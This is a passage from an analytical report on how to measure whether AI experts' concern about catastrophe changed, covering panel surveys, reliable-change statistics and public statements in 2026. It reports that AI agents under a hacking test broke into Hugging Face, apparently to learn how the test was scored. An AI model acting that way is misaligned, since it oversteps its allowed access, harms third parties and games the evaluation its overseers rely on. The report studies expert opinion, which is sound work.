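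The change looks larger if we count the level each person thought most likely, as the institute also did. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. But someone who gives 36% to level 7 and 34% to level 8 can swap the two by moving two percentage points from level 7 to level 8, which raises their expected level by only 0.02. A small change of opinion can move many people across a threshold, as with medians that jump between 5% and 10%.

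### Net and gross change

The average doesn't show how much individual answers moved in both directions. Of the people who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The gross change, the share who moved more than one level in either direction, was 26%. The net change, the share who rose that far minus the share who fell that far, was only 4 percentage points. A repeated cross-section would show only the net change, so 40 people going up while 29 went down would look much like 11 people going up.

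A move of more than one level is large. A panellist who shifted 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 9 would move by only 0.4 levels. It would be surprising if a quarter of a well-informed group had really changed their outlook by more than one level in nine months, so some of the gross change may be random error.

Suppose that nobody changed their mind at all. Suppose also that the panellists' expected levels have a standard deviation of 1, and that two answers from the same person correlate at .62, as ratings of life satisfaction did when people gave them twice within an hour. The difference between a person's two answers would then have a standard deviation of

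√(2 × (1 − 0.62)) = 0.87

With normally distributed errors, about 25% of people would appear to move by more than one level, almost exactly what the institute found. If the panellists' expected levels had a standard deviation of 0.7, the share would be about 10%. Both standard deviations are assumptions, and people who spend 44 minutes on a survey may give steadier answers than people rating their lives. Still, random error could plausibly account for between two fifths and nearly all of the large moves. To find out how much, the institute would have to ask some panellists the same question twice within a week or two.

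The rise in the average is less likely to be random error, because errors in both directions mostly cancel out. The panel had about 60 superforecasters, so at least 200 of the 264 people must have been experts. If individual changes have a standard deviation of about 0.9, the standard error of the experts' average change is about 0.06, and the rise of 0.20 is about three times that. So the experts' average answer very probably rose, even if most of the individuals who seemed to change their minds did not really do so.

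The large moves also can't explain much of that rise. If the large rises and large falls both averaged one and a half levels, the surplus of four rises per hundred people would have raised the average by only 0.06. Unless the large rises were much bigger than the large falls, the rest must have come from people who rose by less than a level. The typical change was probably a small rise, as one would expect if the panelists had all seen the same year of AI progress.

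### Impact and worry

Silver's scale measures the size of AI's effect, so a higher level doesn't mean that someone is more worried. Electricity and the printing press had large effects and did more good than harm. In the same wave, 69.8% of superforecasters, the group that raised its forecast of impact the most, expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public.

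The scale can also include disaster. The rise of humans was a catastrophe for many other species, and a panellist who expects AI to end civilisation could reasonably put AI at level 10. A forecast could therefore rise from 8 to 9 because the panellist has become either more afraid of AI or more hopeful about it.

Like the AI Futures and AI Impacts dates, the panel's forecast of when AI will become very capable doesn't measure worry. In Wave 8 the median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. To qualify, the system had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

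### Catastrophe if progress is slow or rapid

In the next survey, Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked about danger directly. It defined a catastrophe as a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists gave conditional forecasts, estimating the chance of an AI-related catastrophe if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and again if it was rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers.

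| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert thus thought a catastrophe this century was five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written explanations that fast progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely, with a median estimate of 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

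In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe defined the same way. LEAP's 2% and 10% don't show that experts have since become less worried, because the panel consists of different people and its forecasts are conditional on a scenario.

The conditional forecasts can show why concern rises. As in Carlsmith's GPT-6 example, a person's overall estimate should be the average of their conditional estimates, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is.

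The following example is invented, except for the 2% and 10% in the first row, which are the median expert's figures for the slow and rapid scenarios. The example adds a moderate scenario between those two.

| | Chance of slow, moderate, rapid | Risk in each | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 30%, 50%, 20% | 2%, 5%, 10% | 5.1% |
| Later: rapid progress looks likelier | 10%, 40%, 50% | 2%, 5%, 10% | 7.2% |
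| Later: AI looks more dangerous | 30%, 50%, 20% | 3%, 7%, 14% | 7.2% |

An expert who reported only the overall figure would report a rise from 5.1% to 7.2% in both cases. In the first case, they have learned that AI is improving faster than they thought but consider each scenario as dangerous as before. In the second, they expect the same progress but trust the precautions less. Ana and Ben's estimates differed in the same way, and researchers can use the panel to look for this difference in hundreds of real people.

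If both parts change, the overall risk rises five points to 10.1%. The change in expected progress accounts for 2.1 of those points if counted first and 2.9 if counted second, so an analyst should report both figures. The calculation also has to start from each person's own answers, because multiplying the median probability of a scenario by the median risk can give a result that no panellist believes.

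The conditional forecasts don't show that rapid progress itself would multiply the risk by five. Progress might be slow because governments had agreed to restrain AI, and those governments might also be better at preventing disasters. So the institute says the comparison only partly identifies the extra risk from rapid progress. The forecasts also depend on the state of AI in 2030 but run to 2100, and only one of the ten points in the rapid scenario comes before 2031. A panellist could change the other nine because of a new opinion about the 2060s.

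The panel also expects rapid progress to bring large benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. So if panellists come to think rapid progress is more likely, their hopes and their fears should both increase, and a question like Pew's might not show this.

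### A share of votes reported as a probability

To calculate an overall risk from these forecasts, one needs to know how likely the panellists think each scenario is. The first survey instead asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the progress so far. The original report presented the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030 and a 28% chance of the slow one.

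An expected share of votes can be very different from the probability of winning. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 45% of the vote in a two-way race may give that candidate almost no chance of winning. Two panellists could both answer 23% for the rapid scenario in the same way. One thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everybody will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. The other is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to be impressed enough to choose "rapid". The first panellist sees a 23% chance that "rapid" will be the most popular answer, and the second sees almost none.

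Critics pointed this out soon after the report appeared in November 2025. One of the researchers at first defended calling the figures probabilities, but specified that each was the chance that a scenario would be the best match. By early December the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The original wording had some basis, because the share of votes that a person expects is also the chance that a randomly chosen panellist will vote that way. But readers had taken the figure as a forecast about AI rather than about a colleague's opinion in 2030.

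The error makes a change in the average hard to interpret. If the institute repeats the question and the average rises from 23% to 35%, panellists may have come to expect faster progress, or they may only have noticed that their colleagues are easily impressed. The institute has also said that the panel's membership may change by 2030, so a panellist might revise their answer because they expect different people to vote.

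Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one has AI doing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots that can make coffee in some homes. A panellist who expects less progress than that still has to choose it as the best match. The researcher who replied said other people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Panellists who disagree that much about the present may have different futures in mind when they give the same answer.

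The later question about artificial general intelligence also depends on the panel's future opinion, but it avoids the first problem because the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree. That will either happen or not, so the answer of 80% is a probability.

### Who stays and what repetition does to them

A panel avoids the composition effect only for the people who remain in it. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, then by 4% between the second and the third. Many experts apparently tried the survey once and decided that it was too much work. The second wave had 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The comparison of expected levels covers 264 people, about two thirds of the experts and superforecasters who completed any of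 the first three surveys.

Experts who left the panel may have changed their minds differently from those who stayed. Someone who had lost interest in AI would be more likely to skip a survey about it and less likely to have raised their forecast of its impact. If a third of the original experts left and their forecasts stayed the same, the average rise for the whole group would have been 0.13 of a level instead of 0.20. The rise would disappear only if the missing experts had lowered their forecasts by an average of 0.40. That seems unlikely, because people who left because they were busy should resemble those who stayed.

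Answering surveys can also change the panellists. By Wave 8, the questions would have taken about six hours for an expert who answered every wave at the median pace, and about twelve for a superforecaster. Panellists had read background information on AI each month and written down their reasons, and they could compare their forecasts with others' once the institute published the results. This may have made them better informed than colleagues outside the panel. It could also have drawn them towards the average, which may partly explain why the superforecasters moved closer to the experts. The institute could check for these effects by comparing the first answers of people who join late with the answers of long-standing members.

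The background information is part of the question, and it can go out of date. In the third survey, the institute asked what share of US working hours AI would assist by 2030, and told panellists that the current figure was about 2%. The median expert forecast 18%. A newer version of the study behind the 2% suggested about 4%. If the institute updates the figure before asking again, some people may raise their forecasts just because they start from a higher number. If it doesn't, it will be showing them a figure it knows is doubtful. Murphy and colleagues see the chance to improve questions before repeating them as an advantage of a long-running panel, but each improvement makes it harder to measure how answers have changed. One solution is to give the old version to a random half of the panel.

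### Events during and after a survey

When a survey stays open for three weeks, some people can also answer before an important piece of news and others after it. In Wave 8, panellists forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone who answered after that could look up most of the answer.

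The same news might have affected the repeated question on AI's impact, but probably not by much. If answers arrived at an even pace, about 18% came on or after May 8. The news would have had to raise those late answers by more than a full level to produce the whole rise of 0.20. The institute could check this by comparing early and late answers, although people who answer late may differ in other ways.

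Important news can also come just after a survey closes. In Wave 4, which ended on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that an OpenAI model has since reached 33%. A reader pointed out that this meant solving only five of 15 problems. Even so, the experts' forecast for 2030 had come true before the institute published it. An expert who would have revised it the following week cannot do so until the institute repeats the question.

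Wave 9 has the same limitation. Two days after it closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two new Anthropic models. Wave 10, which ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026, was about AI's benefits, and its reported results include no repeated question on risk. The panel's forecasts of catastrophe were therefore collected only once, before that summer's attack on Hugging Face. If the institute repeats them after a year, as it plans to do with its recurring questions, the second set will come in about May or June 2027.

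## The summer and autumn of 2026: incidents, resignations and public statements

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveyed experts about catastrophe in May and June 2026, a few weeks before AI agents broke into a company during a test. In the months that followed, many experts said publicly that AI frightened them. Some had been saying this for years, so the number of warnings doesn't by itself show that concern rose.

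### From July to November

On July 16 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. On July 20 OpenAI traced the attack to what were probably its own AI agents, whose hacking ability it had been testing, according to its incident report. The researchers running the test had not known, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

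On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Only 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, had signed a June 2024 letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI. The letters made different requests, so comparing them doesn't measure how much belief changed, but speaking up had clearly become more common. Not every call to slow down was a response to the break-in. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on July 9 that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040.

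The most alarming statements came within a few days in September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, September 9). According to NDTV, he said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that they really did believe this, and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

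Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". A day later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". On September 12, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and let outsiders evaluate its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him that weekend. TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) called this a rare show of unity.

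The dispute continued into late November. Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. The neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

### What the same people had said before

A statement made in September shows a change only if the same person made an earlier one to compare it with, as several of these people did.

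| Person | Earlier statement | Statement in 2026 | Evidence of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | April 2023: 22% chance of an AI takeover, no deadline | "Meaningful risk" of losing control very soon | Probably expects danger sooner |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026: substantially slowing AI is untenable | The industry should slow down | Yes, about policy |
| Dan Hendrycks | March 2025: rivals would not keep to a voluntary moratorium | Training should pause | Possibly, about policy |
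| Evan Hubinger | November 2025: very worried about future models, not current ones | Over 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | None |
| Dean Ball | Late 2025: under 0.1% chance of doom | AI agents might operate beyond human control | Unclear, since the events differ |
| Elon Musk | March 2023: signed a call for a six-month pause | Supports slowing down | None |
| Yann LeCun | June 2023: fears of AI taking over are "preposterously ridiculous" | Takeover risk is overblown | None |

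Coxon isn't in the table because he has no known earlier public statement on the subject. His resignation shows what he believed in September but not when he came to believe it.

Christiano published several estimates in April 2023. Besides the 22% for takeover, he gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in the same period. He warned that his numbers were unstable, and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another without having learned anything new.

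None of these has a calendar deadline, whereas "the very near term" does set one, though vaguely. In October 2023, however, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's entire energy output. If a takeover requires AI that powerful, and the 22% applies whenever such AI arrives, his estimates implied about a 3% chance of a takeover by 2030 (0.15 × 0.22). He could reasonably call 3% a meaningful risk, so he might not have changed his mind. But 2030 was seven years away then, and "very near term" suggests a much shorter period, so he probably now expects the danger sooner than he did in 2023. It is unclear from his statement whether he has also raised his estimate of how dangerous powerful AI would be once it exists.

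Amodei's change of position is better documented. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was untenable, though he thought slowing it slightly was possible. Eight months later he asked for a slowdown. He may have become more worried about the danger, or he may have come to think that his competitors would agree to slow down.

Hubinger's general position was the same before and after the incidents. Malwarebytes notes that he still rates the risk from current models as low and worries about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. He added that such improvement was "happening faster than we thought", so he may well have raised his estimate. But there is no earlier figure to compare with the one published in September, so any increase can't be measured.

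### One essay, three kinds of change

The forum essay *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is more revealing than most of the experts' statements because its author, who works for an AI safety organisation, describes several changes separately.

One was a change of feeling. The author had read Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments for doom in 2022 and found them intellectually convincing, but the danger "didn't feel that real" until the break-in. In Carlsmith's terms, the author's gut had caught up with a view the author already half accepted.

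OpenAI's handling of the incident also made the author more confident in their long-held view that AI companies could not regulate themselves.

The author's beliefs also changed. They used to scoff at the idea that an AI under evaluation would decide to escape, but after the incident they thought it plainly possible. They also used to put little weight on very powerful AI arriving within six months to two years. They had expected society to have five to ten years to react to a warning, and now feared it could react too late.

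The author had put their p(doom) at 5–15%, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way", and gives no new figure. They call serious loss of control the default path unless society responds, but think that being shifted off that path is "probably more likely than not". They also expect the world to look much the same in fifty years. Their new estimate should therefore be below 50%. It could be 40% or still 15%, although the essay reads as if the author's view has changed a lot.

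### Two surveys without an earlier round

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 7, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The figure almost certainly comes from the Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, which ran online from October 1 to 9. According to Playtech, all of them had published or contributed to papers on AI, peer-reviewed or not. About 44% were in Europe, 26% in Asia and 21% in North America.

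Of these researchers, 54.9% wanted frontier development to slow down (39.2%) or be temporarily suspended (15.7%), while 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. With about a hundred respondents, the margin of error is nearly ten percentage points even if the sample was random, so the true share who wanted a slowdown or suspension could be between 45% and 65%.

The survey has no known earlier round, and older surveys that asked similar questions can't establish a rise or a fall because their wording and samples differ. In the UCL survey of 2024, Tech Brew reported, four in ten researchers said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said that it should. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34% would have been most optimistic about slower progress. The new figure of 55% is well above both, but a comparison of probabilities suggests a fall. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle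 l'humanité ?* reports that over four in ten of the Cybernews respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, whereas 51% of the AI Impacts respondents gave at least 10% for extinction or a similar loss of power.

The other survey looked at national security professionals. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, released the results on September 2, during the alarm, and *Safety Takes a Back Seat* drew attention to the risk of catastrophe. According to *AI and the Future of National Security*, the institute collected answers from 111 people between April 30 and July 15, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The institute calls the survey the first of its kind, so it has no earlier round either.

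The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050. A third expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said she was sure the incidents would have influenced the answers, and described the results as a baseline. She also said many respondents had revised their predictions in the preceding months, so their views were already changing before July.

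Of the 111 respondents, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. The survey's percentages are therefore a poor estimate of what security officials in general think, but the institute could learn a lot by asking the same people again.

### Four explanations for the alarm

Experts might sound more worried in September than in June for at least four reasons. The incidents may have taught them something. The incidents may also have reminded them of an old worry. Other people's statements may have made it safer to speak. Or journalists may have given more space to people who were already alarmed. These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different things.

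| Explanation | Anonymous surveys of the same people | People who had been unconcerned |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Concern rises and mostly stays up | Many become worried and can say what surprised them |
| Salience | Concern rises, then fades as the news does | Little change, since they have no old worry to recall |
| Safer to speak | Concern was already high and barely changes | No change |
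| Press selection | No change | No change, but the press quotes them less |

The case that new information caused the change in worry is strongest where someone's prediction had failed. The forum author had thought the idea of an AI escaping from a test was ridiculous, and then it happened. The sceptics in the 2023 debate project had said that a real demonstration of danger would worry them. The break-in was closer to the demonstration they had discussed than anything they had seen in 2023, though it was not the same.

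The incident gave less new information to people who had expected one like it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June, panellists most often expected a major AI harm event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that a major event, if one happened by 2050, would come by 2031. An attack that killed nobody should not have surprised the panellists much. TimesLIVE also points out that there had been no major case of AI intentionally harming people.

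Several prominent people who had been unconcerned stayed that way. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (November 2026) cites LeCun as saying that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will mediate what people read and hear. TVW doesn't date the remark, so it is weak evidence that he kept this view through the autumn. Jensen Huang's estimate of 0% is more recent. Brad Gerstner, whose firm has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, called the fears utter nonsense, according to Dnes.bg's *От страх до пълни глупости... ИИ може да ни заличи*, a Bulgarian summary of a Business Insider article. People with money at stake are slower to accept bad news, but an investor would also want to know if his companies were about to cause a disaster.

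Ball could be the best test of whether experts' worry has changed, since he had put the probability of doom below 0.1% and now works at OpenAI. His essay describes the possibility of "self-sovereign" agents that earn money and buy their own computing power, which Axios calls unsettling. But he can describe that possibility without thinking it likely, and such agents could exist without anyone dying. A new estimate from him, for the same event as the old one, would be better evidence of a change than a dozen new warnings from people who had always been worried.

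The idea that speaking became safer best fits what happened in September. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a crowd's behaviour can change abruptly when each person waits for a certain number of others to act first. Suppose that ten employees of an AI company all privately put the risk at 20%. One is willing to say so publicly before anyone else does, another will do so after one colleague has spoken, another after two, and so on. All ten will eventually speak if the first one does, but none will if that person has a reason to keep quiet. If the first employee kept quiet in August and spoke in September, a journalist could count no warnings in August and ten in September, although all ten put the risk at 20% throughout.

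Coxon said that colleagues had voiced their fears in private, and NDTV reports that many of them spoke publicly after he did. The security survey found a similar gap between private and public statements. According to the institute, respondents strongly supported mandatory regulation anonymously, but this had not led to broad public calls for it. The evidence for that consensus is a little weaker than the press release suggests. According to the release, 93% of the 42 cybersecurity experts favoured mandatory rules, but according to the institute's summary, 93% favoured some regulatory standard and only 26% chose mandatory requirements across all sectors.

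Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published on July 24, reports that its journalists privately ask almost every AI leader which AI risk worries them most, and that almost all name an engineered pathogen. If fear of losing control of AI had been widespread but unspoken, one might expect more of them to mention it. But the journalists were asking leaders, not ordinary staff, and someone who names a pathogen first may also fear losing control.

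Business Insider suggested another reason for alarm among AI companies' staff. Researchers often want to do good, so companies such as Anthropic recruit them by telling them that the technology is dangerous and that they can help make it safe. People who accept are more likely than others to predict disaster. This may well explain why concern is high at Anthropic, but it doesn't explain a rise between July and September, because the company can't have replaced its staff in two months.

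Newspapers drew different conclusions from what is almost certainly the same survey, which demonstrates press selection. Sandle's headline was about alarm over self-improving systems. Alliancy reported in its headline that researchers mainly feared how people would use AI, which is also accurate, because 37.9% of respondents chose human misuse as the greatest risk of the next decade and 20.4% chose misaligned AI.

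Journalists also presented old survey answers as evidence of new concern. NDTV cited a survey of more than 270 experts as a sign of growing worry, but the experts had answered in late 2025, and the University of Queensland had announced the results on June 5 in *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). In November TVW quoted a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who cited the AI Impacts median of 10%, which dates from December 2024. The most quotable figures can also come from a small group. Omni reports that the estimates of 60–80% in Svenska Dagbladet's Nordic questionnaire came from three mathematics professors, all at Chalmers university in Gothenburg.

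Press coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because Coxon's resignation and the July letter did not come from journalists. Most likely, the incidents gave some people new information, and the September wave of statements mainly reflected a change in who was willing to speak. Most of those who spoke and whose earlier views are on record had already been worried. How much anonymous concern rose is unknown, because the October survey had different respondents and questions from the surveys before July.

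### How long such concern lasts

It is too soon to tell whether any rise in experts' concern after the incidents will last, but researchers have tracked public concern after other shocks. Gallup asked Americans how worried they were that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism. About a quarter were at least somewhat worried in the spring of 2000, compared with nearly six in ten in early October 2001, after the September 11 attacks. By the end of November, most of that rise had disappeared, but the share was still about 35%, above its level in 2000.

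The economist Justin Gallagher found a slower decline in the precautions people take against a risk. His 2014 study showed that the number of flood insurance policies in US communities rose by about 9% after a flood, then fell back to its earlier level over roughly nine years. A single flood adds one year to a record that may cover decades, so it should change a well-informed person's estimate of the risk slightly and permanently. The decline suggests that people gave the recent flood too much weight and then forgot it. Communities that had not flooded but received the same television stations also bought more insurance. Their increase was about a third as large, so news coverage alone can lead people to buy insurance, though it has less effect than direct experience.

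A decline in worry after an event doesn't prove that worry rose only because the event was salient. Every month without another attack after September 2001 was a reason to worry a little less about terrorism. Likewise, if OpenAI and its competitors go a year without another serious incident, an expert who raised their estimate of the risk in July could reasonably lower it.

The few findings about AI suggest that some changes last. In Pew's surveys, Americans' overall concern jumped in 2023 and has stayed near that level. About half of the researchers whom Vael Gates interviewed said months later that the interview had a lasting effect on them. Neither finding is about an accident, though, and a long conversation may leave a deeper impression than a news story.

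The incidents of 2026 also differ from a single attack or flood because they kept coming. Each new disclosure could remind experts of the danger before the previous one had faded from memory, and could also be real evidence that companies had not fixed the problem. Steady concern through the autumn could therefore be explained by the reminders or by the evidence.

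## How to design a measurement of change

If someone had asked the same AI researchers the same questions shortly before and shortly after the break-in at Hugging Face, it would be much easier to tell whether they became more worried. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel came closest to doing this, but it has asked about catastrophe only once. A survey designed to detect such a change would need seven steps.

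| Step | Error it reduces |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the event, deadline and conditions, and ask separately about probability, worry and priority | Changes in the question; mixing belief with feeling |
| 2. Return to the same people, and add a fresh sample | Changes in who answers |
| 3. Ask a random part of the group again within two weeks | Mistaking random error for change |
| 4. Have respondents rate imaginary people | Changes in use of the scale |
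| 5. Ask what changed, and name possible causes in advance | Wrong explanations of a change |
| 6. Spread the interviews over time | Crediting one event with the effects of others |
| 7. Publish the whole distribution | Misleading averages |

### What to ask

The probability question should name an event and a deadline, for example a disaster caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050. Researchers can then ask it again under a condition, such as no government restricting the training of advanced AI. If someone's first answer falls from one survey to the next while their second stays the same, they have probably become more hopeful about governments rather than about the technology.

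A separate question should ask how worried the person has felt about this disaster in the past week, from 0 to 10. Noah Smith's sick rabbit should affect that answer more than it affects his probability estimate. A third question should ask whether society should put more effort into preventing the disaster. That answer can fall just because other people have started working on the problem.

Even with a fixed deadline, estimates should fall as safe years pass. Someone who sees a 1% risk by the end of 2030 and a 10% risk by the end of 2050 should, if nothing has happened by January 2031, put the 2050 risk at (10 − 1) ÷ (100 − 1), or 9.1%. If researchers ask about both deadlines at the start, they can calculate this figure for each person and count only differences from it as changes of mind.

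### The same people and a fresh sample

Suppose 250 AI researchers rate their worry at 5.0 on average. Fifty of them, who averaged 4.2, drop out before the second wave. The other 200 averaged 5.2 in the first wave and 5.5 in the second. The published average rises by 0.5, but the average among researchers who answered both times rises by only 0.3. The other 0.2 comes from less worried researchers dropping out.

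The fresh sample helps show what happened to the dropouts. If it averages about 5.3, their worry probably rose as much as everyone else's. If it averages 4.9, either the dropouts became calmer or taking part in the survey made the remaining members more worried. This check is rough because a fresh sample of 250 has a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, if the answers have a standard deviation of 2, and it still misses people who never answer surveys.

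Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, warn that people surveyed more than once may repeat their earlier answers, especially when the surveys are close together, which makes real changes look smaller. They propose a "dual randomized survey" with two questionnaires. Each person completes one before an event and the other after it, in random order, so nobody sees the same question twice.

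The dual design works only for events with a known date, such as a scheduled product launch, and it can't show how any one person changed. It also needs many respondents. In one set of simulations, Bertoli and colleagues assumed that a fifth of panel members would repeat their old answers. An ordinary panel was better with 1,000 respondents, and the dual design became better at about 3,500. The dual design would need fewer people if the event had a larger effect, but most expert surveys are so small that an ordinary panel is the safer choice.

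### How far one person has to move

Psychotherapists also need to know whether a change in someone's answers is real. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed a reliable change index to test whether a patient's score had changed by more than measurement error would explain. The calculation has three steps:

error of one answer = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

error of a difference = √2 × error of one answer

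smallest reliable change = 1.96 × error of a difference

Suppose answers on a 0–10 worry scale have a standard deviation of 2 and a retest reliability of 0.7, which is about the reliability of single questions on life satisfaction. The standard error is then 2 × √0.3, or 1.10, for one answer and 1.55 for the difference between two answers. One person's answer would have to change by just over 3.0 points to be distinguishable from measurement error at the 95% level, or by four points if the scale allows only whole numbers.

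This standard is demanding, but about 12 of 250 people who hadn't changed at all would still meet it by chance. *Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound* describes looser versions. Replacing 1.96 with 1.65 lowers the threshold to 2.6 points, but wrongly counts one in ten unchanged people as changed, instead of one in twenty. Someone who moves two points may still have changed their mind, so it would be wrong to call them unchanged. *Reliable change and the reliable change index* calls people who fall short of the threshold "indeterminate".

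Researchers can detect smaller changes by asking more often. If they compare the average of two answers before an event with the average of two answers after it, the threshold falls to 2.1 points, provided the errors are independent. Repeated answers after the event also show whether a change lasted. *The Duration-Adjusted Reliable Change Index* adapts the method to symptom changes of different lengths.

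Jacobson and Truax also required that therapy move the patient out of the dysfunctional range or into the normal one before a change counted as clinically significant. This requirement has no equivalent for worry about AI, because nobody knows what a healthy level would be.

Much smaller changes are detectable in a group's average. The table uses the same assumed standard deviation and reliability.

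| Design | Standard error of the mean change | Smallest mean change that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| The same 250 people, asked twice | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Two separate samples of 250 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Two separate samples would need about 830 people each to match the panel's precision. The panel is more precise because it removes stable differences between people, so someone whose worry stays at 8 and someone whose worry stays at 2 both contribute a change of zero. The panel's standard error of 0.10 also assumes that everyone's true worry moved by the same amount. If the true changes had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error would be 0.12.

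All these figures depend on the survey's reliability, which researchers can estimate by asking a random part of the group again within two weeks. With 100 people and a result of 0.7, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.79, and the threshold for one person from 3.6 points down to 2.5. The survey will look more reliable than it is if people remember and repeat their first answers, and less reliable if important news comes between the two answers. If there is such news, the researchers should discard the estimate and try again in a quieter two weeks.

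### Ratings of imaginary people

The reliable change index can't show whether someone has begun to use the scale differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) presents anchoring vignettes, a method meant to solve the related problem of different people using the same scale differently. Respondents rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate several imaginary people described in short passages. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in those ratings show differences in how people use the scale.

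In one test, respondents in parts of China and Mexico rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexico had recently voted its ruling party out of office in a free election. But 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of an imaginary man who lacks clean drinking water, can't vote and "suffers in silence". When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with the ratings that person gave to imaginary people in short descriptions, called vignettes, the Mexicans ranked above the Chinese.

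A survey about AI could describe three people. Lena thinks about AI risk only when someone mentions it, Tom thinks about it every week but hasn't changed his plans, and Maria loses sleep over it and has changed careers because of it. Suppose that a respondent gives these ratings in two waves:

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | 2 | 0 |
| Tom | 5 | 2 |
| Maria | 8 | 6 |
| The respondent | 6 | 4 |

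The respondent's own rating fell by two points, but they still place themselves between Tom and Maria. King and colleagues give a simplified formula that makes the comparison more exact:

adjusted level = (own rating − lowest vignette) ÷ (highest vignette − lowest vignette)

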